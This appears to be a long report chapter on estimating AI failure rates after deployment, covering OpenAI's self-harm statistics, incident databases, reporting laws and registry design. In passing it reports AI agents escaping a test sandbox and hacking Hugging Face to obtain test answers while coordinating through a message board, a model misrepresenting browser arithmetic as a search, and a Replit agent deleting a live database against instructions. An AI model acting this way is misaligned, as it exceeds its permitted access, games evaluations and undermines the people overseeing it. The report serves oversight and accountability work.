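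The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may well choose a temporary chat, so these gaps could matter more for that subject than for most.

*Wink* (2026) applies the same approach to coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps. To find out whether misbehaviour was also common outside the sessions users had disliked, the researchers ran their classifiers on a tenth of daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions, and on another 42,920 sessions sampled from five weeks of use. They required a precision of at least 80%, meaning at least four in five flagged sessions really contained the misbehaviour.

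Precision alone does not give the true share, because a classifier also misses cases. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of sessions with a precision of 80%, so it correctly flags 4% of all sessions. The true share of sessions with misbehaviour is then 5% if the classifier finds 80% of them, but 10% if it finds only 40%.

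### OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also gave similar estimates for two other kinds of distress and compared the August and October versions of GPT-5.

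| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Undesired replies in difficult tests, August | 23% | 73% | 50% |
| Undesired replies in difficult tests, October | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Fall in difficult tests | 61% | 89% | 94% |
| Fall in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

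OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, which outside clinicians reviewed, so a reply can count as a failure without encouraging anyone to self-harm. Clinicians also graded replies, and judged that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, an older model.

The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a second clinician would have reached a different verdict on about one in four. Because that disagreement is much larger than the 9% of replies judged undesired, a stricter or more lenient panel could change the 9% figure a great deal.

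### Difficult tests and ordinary conversations

OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The 9% is therefore not the share of suicidal users whom ChatGPT failed. The result also depends on which difficult conversations go into the test. An addendum to the model's system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing, reports another test of the same two versions. In that test, the share of undesired replies to users who expressed an intent to harm themselves fell from 13% to 7%, compared with 23% to 9% in the test above.

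The failure rate in real use has two parts:

undesired replies per message = share of messages about suicide × share of those that get an undesired reply

OpenAI has published an estimate of the first part, 0.05%. ChatGPT would give 4.5 such replies per 100,000 messages if the second part were 9%, as in the difficult test, and 0.45 if it were 0.9%. The 65% fall in real use is not enough to calculate the second part, because OpenAI gave only the relative change. That share could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

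Scores on difficult tests may not even show whether a model's failure rate in use has gone up or down. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with their own forecasting method. They take recent conversations, delete the last reply, have an unreleased model write a new one, and grade it. Once the model is in use, they grade its real replies in the same way. In 13 cases, the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult tests did so in 7, little better than chance. On suicide and self-harm, however, OpenAI's own figures for the test and for real use fell by similar amounts.

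Checking these forecasts produced some real failure rates. For example, GPT-5.4 used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented this as a search, a failure called "calculator hacking", in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about once in 2,800. The forecast had been 1.7 per 100,000. Most forecasts were much closer, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the failure rates would be the same as the previous model's. Developers therefore still have to measure failure rates after release.

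OpenAI's more recent figures on self-harm come from tests. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and a new way to simulate long conversations, but gives no new estimate of how many users discuss suicide. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI repeats the warning that error rates on difficult conversations do not represent average use. It built that test, too, around cases its models had handled badly. In August 2026, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on self-harm between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous ChatGPT model. A month later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who discuss suicide.

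### An estimate for the whole United States

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues use OpenAI's figures to estimate failures across all chatbots in the United States. They first put the question into a standard format called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe): "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

| Part | In this case |
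|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year |

The subject and opportunity together define the denominator, and the risk event defines what counts as a failure. An analyst who fills in all four parts therefore has to state the denominator.

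No source counts these conversations directly, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated their number from ChatGPT's weekly users. They assumed that 18% of those users were in the United States and scaled up to include other chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic, which gave about 34 million US users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15% to get weekly exposures. To estimate failures, they used OpenAI's results on difficult conversations and assumed that 60% of exposures got an undesired reply until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

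| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 4 million | 12 million |
| Failures | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by two-thirds, but the number of conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell by almost half. By this estimate each conversation had become safer, but someone who saw only the number of failures would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

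The yearly totals do not show a sharp change during 2025. If use grew steadily that year, the same assumptions imply that failures rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods cannot show a rise and fall within one of them.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

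- Chatbots fail in ordinary conversations as often as in OpenAI's difficult tests.
- The 0.15% holds for every week of both years and for every company's chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week. Someone who returns every week counts 52 times a year, so 12 million exposures are not 12 million people.
- People use the default model, and models older than GPT-4o failed as often as GPT-4o did.
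- OpenAI's categories match the question. In fact, its 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support, and its "undesired" replies include milder faults than a failure to discourage suicide.

The assumption about difficult tests probably makes the failure totals far too high. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, there would have been 240,000 failures in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by almost half, provided the gap between tests and ordinary use stayed the same in both years. The trend is therefore more reliable than the totals, but it is still uncertain because difficult tests have a poor record of predicting the direction of change.

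The size of the fall is also doubtful. A drop from 60% to 8% means the October version of GPT-5 gave 87% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's clinicians found only 52% fewer. If both the 8% and the clinicians' 52% are right, GPT-4o's rate was about 17%, and the overall failure rate fell only slightly, from 17% in 2024 to about 14% in 2025. The clinicians may have graded different conversations from those used in the automated test, so it isn't clear which comparison is better.

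Mengesha and colleagues are cautious about the trend. They assumed that each failure total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from these ranges many times. The pattern they call "mitigating", in which exposure grows and the failure rate does not, received a weight of 58.6%. "Escalating", in which the failure rate rises, received 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

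These weights depend on ranges that the researchers estimated roughly. The method also draws failures and exposures independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would change both totals and leave the rate the same, so in this respect the method exaggerates the uncertainty. The researchers used news-based incident databases for lower bounds, but these could not narrow the ranges much because few such conversations make the news.

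### Why rare events are hard to measure

OpenAI notes that when an event is this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the people or messages that show signs of distress and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table applies this classifier to a million cases at three of the frequencies OpenAI reported.

| True share | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
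|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 999 | 43% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

In the first row, the classifier flags 0.23% of users when the true share is 0.15%. The company can correct for this with the formula hospitals can use for imperfect radiology labels, but it must know the false-flag rate very precisely. If staff read 10,000 ordinary conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate would be about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected share of users could then be from 0.06% to 0.21%.

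Checking only the flagged conversations takes less work. If staff read 500 of them and found that 57% were real cases, they would know the precision to within about four percentage points. But this would not reveal the missed cases. The classifier in the first row misses 150 people among nearly a million it did not flag, or about one in 6,700. Staff who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would expect to find one or two, far too few to estimate the sensitivity.

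False flags make the situation look more common than it is, and they also distort the failure rate. Suppose the chatbot replies badly to 10% of people who really are at risk and to none of those whom the classifier flagged by mistake. The measured failure rate among all flagged conversations would then be only 5.7%, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

Even with a perfect classifier, a random sample contains few failures. In a sample of a million messages, about 500 would concern suicide. If the chatbot replied badly to 2% of them, there would be 10 failures, and the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 1.0% to 3.7%. Developers use difficult tests partly because they produce enough failures to compare two models. OpenAI says its sampling cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

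### Whether outsiders can trust the figures

OpenAI sets the definition of an undesired reply, runs the classifier and decides which results to publish. It expects to keep revising its definitions and tools, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A reported rate could therefore fall because the definition became narrower. The company also has a financial interest in the results because it faces a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, which a California court has combined into one proceeding.

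Logs also don't show what happened to the user. Someone may ignore a dangerous reply or come to harm after a good one. Logs can therefore give the rate of bad replies, but estimating the rate of injuries or deaths would require linking conversations to medical or death records, which raises serious privacy problems.

The companies' main reason for not sharing logs is privacy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that developers usually cannot give users' conversations to academics or safety organisations. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a conversation about suicide, which may be as sensitive as a medical record. But an auditor could draw and grade a sample on the company's own computers and publish only the totals, so privacy is a weaker reason to refuse all outside checks.

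Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, propose using public conversations instead of the developer's private logs. They tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates in those replies with the rates in OpenAI's private logs. On average, the public data gave rates within about a factor of three of the private ones.

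This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a halving of the rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for failures that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. People who knew their chats would become public may also have avoided sensitive subjects. Outsiders could not have discovered these errors, because only OpenAI had the private rates for comparison. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check newer public collections against their logs in the same way.

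Developers can also commit to a forecast in advance. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results from real use, and they suggest including forecasts and outcomes in system cards. Publishing both would make it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards, although readers would still have to trust the company's account of the outcome.

Without logs, outsiders can still test a chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the US non-profit Common Sense Media, describes a 2026 test with more than 4,000 prompts. OpenAI had promised to alert parents to dangerous conversations, but before the test the institute had listed the rate of missed alerts as something outsiders did not know. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's,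 and received no alerts. If the accounts were independent trials, this result would be unlikely if alerts reached parents more than about a fifth of the time. But the accounts were new and the conversations were staged, so the rate for real families could be quite different.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI has already disclosed more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. To interpret the count, readers would need at least the number of conversations OpenAI screened, the number it flagged and its rule for making referrals.

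## Public AI incident databases and new duties to report

People who cannot see a developer's logs learn about most AI failures from the news, and several public databases collect these stories. Readers can easily mistake the entries for measurements. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices) "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study, though the source was the informal blog post. A collection of news stories cannot show how much fraud takes place.

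Governments have also begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. Compulsory reports should miss fewer failures than news coverage does, but companies do not have to report how much their systems are used.

### How three databases collect and count incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, curates the AI Incident Database. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports. Abraham and colleagues warn that the database contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones.

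The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to find AI incidents in the news automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could have; and events that are neither. If articles about the same event receive different labels, the event gets the most common one.

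The software OECD uses adds articles to an event for only four days. OECD expects later articles to be misclassified as separate events, so coverage of a lawsuit months later could appear as a second incident. OECD gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards, about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. It changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records, so a trend across that date may reflect the change of method.

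In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing hazards and duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, including 6,129 found only in the OECD monitor. Even at 10 entries a day, the monitor would have added about 6,700 since November 2024 alone, so the researchers must have removed or merged many of them. A raw count from the monitor therefore includes hazards and duplicates as well as distinct harmful events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more cautiously, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of media coverage.

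*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) covers only AI agents, which act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending emails. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records, each supported by a link and a quotation. The collection does not enrol agents that worked properly, so it is not a registry in the sense that the hip and heart registries are.

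| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this figure depends on how many vulnerabilities and demonstrations researchers published. If they had published twice as many, with the same small share of harmful cases, the figure would have been about 25%, even though the agents would have been no safer.

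The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those on fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. But most of the records on assistants are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of record types, the shares were 45% and 42%.

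The researchers state that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". The counts depend on who publishes. A single research website supplied the largest block of records, companies that disclose their faults are more visible, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Duplicate records cannot be used to estimate how many incidents the search missed, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

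### A test against compulsory collision reports

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. These reports make it possible to check news-based counts of driverless car incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of reported collisions with the monthly number of autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

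They first calculated the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance of the two counts ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The covariance is positive if the two counts tend to be above average in the same months. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the counts lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.123 and its square is 0.015, so a linear relation accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in either count.

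With this many months of data, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the true correlation could be zero or modest. News coverage often comes late, so the researchers also shifted the news-based series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a lag of two months, was not statistically significant.

They then sorted the months into six phases of risk, separately for each source. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. They would have agreed in 9.7% by chance, given how often each phase appeared in each source. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

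kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The sources agreed in 13 of 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

Incident counts based on news reports can mislead, as they did after Cruise's driverless service was suspended in October 2023. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the average number of incidents in the news-based series was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to a surge in media coverage.

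The figures also give an upper bound on the reporting fraction. California's data contain 793 collision reports, while the AI Incident Database had 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Even if all 75 were collisions in California, the database would have included fewer than one in ten of the collisions reported there.

### Limits of the test

Many of the 75 differ from the events in California's records, because the database covers incidents outside the state and includes Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car. One of the database's three most serious entries concerns the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. The state's records include minor collisions that few journalists would cover. Agreement is low partly because the two sources cover different events, and the test does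 not show how well news coverage tracks serious crashes.

The phase definitions also limited agreement. The news-based database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which automatically put those months in a phase that never occurred in the state's data. The two sources could therefore agree in at most 39 months, which made a low kappa likely.

The paper also has internal contradictions. It gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. It reports that monthly collisions ranged from 0 to 22, but also that every month had at least one. These errors may not change the result much, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

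Both series are counts, so a month with more collisions may be one in which the cars drove further. Abraham and colleagues had mileage for December 2020 to November 2024, when incidents per mile in the news-based data fell slightly. They attribute the number of incidents to wider use rather than greater risk. This is plausible, but if the rate had not changed, a trend at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

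### Whether experts could do better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot identify the phase of risk from news reports alone, but that a panel of experts could by combining the reports with their own knowledge. They worked through the example themselves and did not convene a panel to test this. Leaving out Tesla, they looked for signs that companies had started or stopped driving in California, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

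The researchers report that the exercise identified two of the most important changes in the data. The nearest changes in the state's collision series came in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the Cruise dates. The researchers also knew the industry's history before they began, so the exercise is weak evidence that a panel could judge an unfamiliar technology. They acknowledge that the dates mark changes in how much companies drove, not in how safe each mile was.

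Their second case, deepfakes, has no compulsory record for comparison. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for these stars and for internet searches, they found that incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher. But someone who makes a thousand fake videos adds at most one star per program, and many people who make deepfakes never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per deepfake.

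### What the new laws require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. For AI medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules already require manufacturers to report injuries.

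These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report safety incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

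| | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority | No routine publication | Not required |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | No routine publication | Not required |
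| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report | Not required |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, all of which involve actual harm. They are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

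*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a fourth kind, which does not require harm. It applies when a model, outside a test designed to produce the behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the paper, Illinois has adopted the same definition.

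Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a California incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers submit the report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) writes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

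### An attack that fell below the threshold

An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the state definition is. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents based on two of its models, one unreleased. The agents escaped a closed test environment, gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena doubted that the state laws covered the attack. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the rule on deception could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete the task, and harder still to argue that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that a developer may have to investigate an incident fully before it knows whether the law requires a report, even though the purpose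 of reporting is to obtain that information.

California officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

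Even if California's first annual summary contains no incidents, developers may have had many escapes of this kind that fell below the reporting threshold. The summary could support a claim about deaths and catastrophes, but not about how often models evade their controls.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena want incident reporting to include events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. They also suggest anonymous, combined reports at regular intervals, so that companies are not punished for finding their own problems.

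### Whether compulsory reports could yield rates

A legal duty can make companies report more of the failures they know about, but none of these laws requires them to report exposure, meaning how much their systems are used. The federal crash reporting order for driverless cars doesn't require it either, and researchers could get this data only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to providing the data needed to calculate a failure rate. Besides the monitoring under Article 72, the Act requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. A provider could often use the logs to count uses of the system, and check a sample of its outputs against the correct answers. An authority that obtained the number of uses and the results of the check could calculate a rate. But providers do not have to include either in the incident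 reports required by Article 73, so those reports alone would give only a count of serious harms.

The state laws are less promising because their thresholds should produce very few reports, so an estimated failure rate would have a wide uncertainty interval even if exposure were known. In California, anonymity would also prevent outsiders from knowing which incidents involved a particular company's models. For example, OpenAI publishes its number of weekly users, but outsiders could not calculate its failure rate by dividing the state's total count by that number.

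The reporting duties also miss failures that go unnoticed. A hiring program that wrongly rejects qualified applicants may breach their rights thousands of times without anyone reporting it, because each applicant sees only a rejection. Monitoring under Article 72 might reveal such errors if providers checked the program's decisions instead of waiting for complaints.

US securities law already requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings from before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of wider social harms, such as damage to the information that people rely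 on. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Because the law defines importance from the investor's point of view, a filing can omit a harm to the public and still comply.

### Looking for evidence of compliance

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz looked for signs that companies had met duties like these. They used software to search reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database for evidence, such as words about monitoring or notification. They found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 for 77.1% of the incidents. Among the incidents to which they judged Article 73 relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities.

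These percentages do not measure how often companies failed to monitor or report. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Article 73 reports go to authorities, not the public, so a journalist may never learn that a company filed one. The duties also did not yet apply when these incidents happened, and the sample was not limited to Europe. Mumtaz and colleagues label the 77.1% "non-compliance", although they acknowledge that missing public evidence can mean either a real failure or poor documentation. The figure is better evidence of how little news reports contain about companies' internal procedures than of non-compliance.

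The study's test for compliance with Article 72 used the way an incident was detected as one of its two indicators, so incidents detected by companies' own monitoring would score well almost by definition. The researchers found full or partial compliance in 87.5% of these incidents, and in 5.3% of those that outsiders had detected. Because of how the test worked, this difference is weak evidence for their suggestion that internal monitoring may improve compliance. Companies' monitoring had also detected only 24 of the incidents, and these are a poor sample of what it catches because, as the researchers note, the database misses problems that companies find and fix privately.

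### The case for incident databases and reporting duties

Collections of incidents can reveal kinds of failure that tests overlook, even when nobody knows how often the systems were used. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Nobody had attacked the agent. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every test involved an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads. Their collection has 92 failures without an attacker, so a developer who used only InjecAgent would not test for a kind of failure that has already caused harm.

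Verified incidents also set a lower bound on the number of failures. Researchers used incident databases this way when they estimated chatbot failures involving self-harm.

Such a bound can be converted into a rate only if the incidents and the exposure cover the same use. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 autonomous vehicle incidents by 23.4 million miles of driving to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, and called this comparable to the crash rate of human drivers. But the miles were all driven in California, while the incidents were not limited to California, so the result is not a lower bound for California or anywhere else. The incident count is also too incomplete to compare with police records of human crashes, since the database misses most minor collisions.

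A single report can also prompt an investigation. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents. OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to its records. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The access covered only 18 days, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A law with a lower threshold and powers of investigation would not have let OpenAI set those limits.

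## Designing a registry for AI models

Joint replacement registries follow every implant, but nobody could check the outcome of every use of a popular AI model. A registry for AI would have to count all uses and check the outcomes of a random sample. The sample gives an estimate of the failure rate, and multiplying that rate by the count gives an estimate of the total number of failures.

### The minimum record

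A useful record needs at least seven fields. The entries here are for an invented program that looks for bleeds on brain scans.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Bleed detector, version 4.2 |
| Surrounding software and settings | Alert threshold 0.6; scanner software 7.1 |
| Deployer | Hospital A |
| Type of task | Emergency head scans of adults |
| Amount of use | 8,400 scans in March |
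| Outcome | 6 missed bleeds and 21 false alarms in 700 audited scans; 1 patient harmed |
| How the outcome was established | Two radiologists reread a random sample without seeing the AI's result |

Proposals for incident reports already include several of these fields. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes recording the exact model and system version, the settings at the time and a log of changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds the system's inputs and outputs. To calculate a failure rate for each version, a registry also needs the version and settings for successful uses.

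A model's version is hard to record because its name alone does not identify the configuration being used. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 replies. Each reply came with a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. The name GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and even the most stable name, a dated version that developers treat as fixed, returned 37. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code represents, and many of the changes may have been to hardware, with no effect on the answers.

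Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two ways to check that a deployed model is still the same one. With cryptographic attestation, secure hardware signs each reply with a key tied to the exact model and settings. The signature is strong evidence, but the developer has to build the signing system. With behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider sends test questions and compares the answers with earlier ones. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but it gives only a probability that the model is the same, and a developer who recognises the questions can defeat it. A simpler first step would be for developers to issue a new registry number whenever they change the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its safety filters.

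The surrounding software matters because the same model can do well in one product and badly in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 test results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. Its statistical model includes a term for how well each model suits each scaffold, because that fit can change the rankings even when the models' average performance stays the same.

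The outcome field should list failures and harms separately. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break down the expected loss per decision:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Suppose a bleed detector is equally accurate at two hospitals, but radiologists catch 90% of its errors at one and 50% at the other. Five times as many errors get past the radiologists at the second. The formula assumes that only failures cause harm, so it leaves out cases such as a chatbot competently helping a fraudster.

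### Existing proposals and who would hold the data

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments register the most advanced models before release. Developers would report each model's size, training data, computing power, test results and monitoring methods, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would keep the information confidential, fine developers who did not comply, and require businesses to use only registered models. This would create a reliable record of models, but the proposal's main list of required information does not include how much each model is used or how many times it fails.

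Other proposals would give each individual system an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its incident and maintenance history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says identifiers could help investigate incidents, but warns that people could steal them. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that write scientific papers, with a public record of the model, its version and the person responsible for it.

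Governments would also need data on use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) divides this data into which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what effects they have. The first kind is hardest to get for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes ways to trace these models, such as hiding a watermark in their weights. A watermark can help show where a model came from but not how often people use it, so the deployer would have to supply that count.

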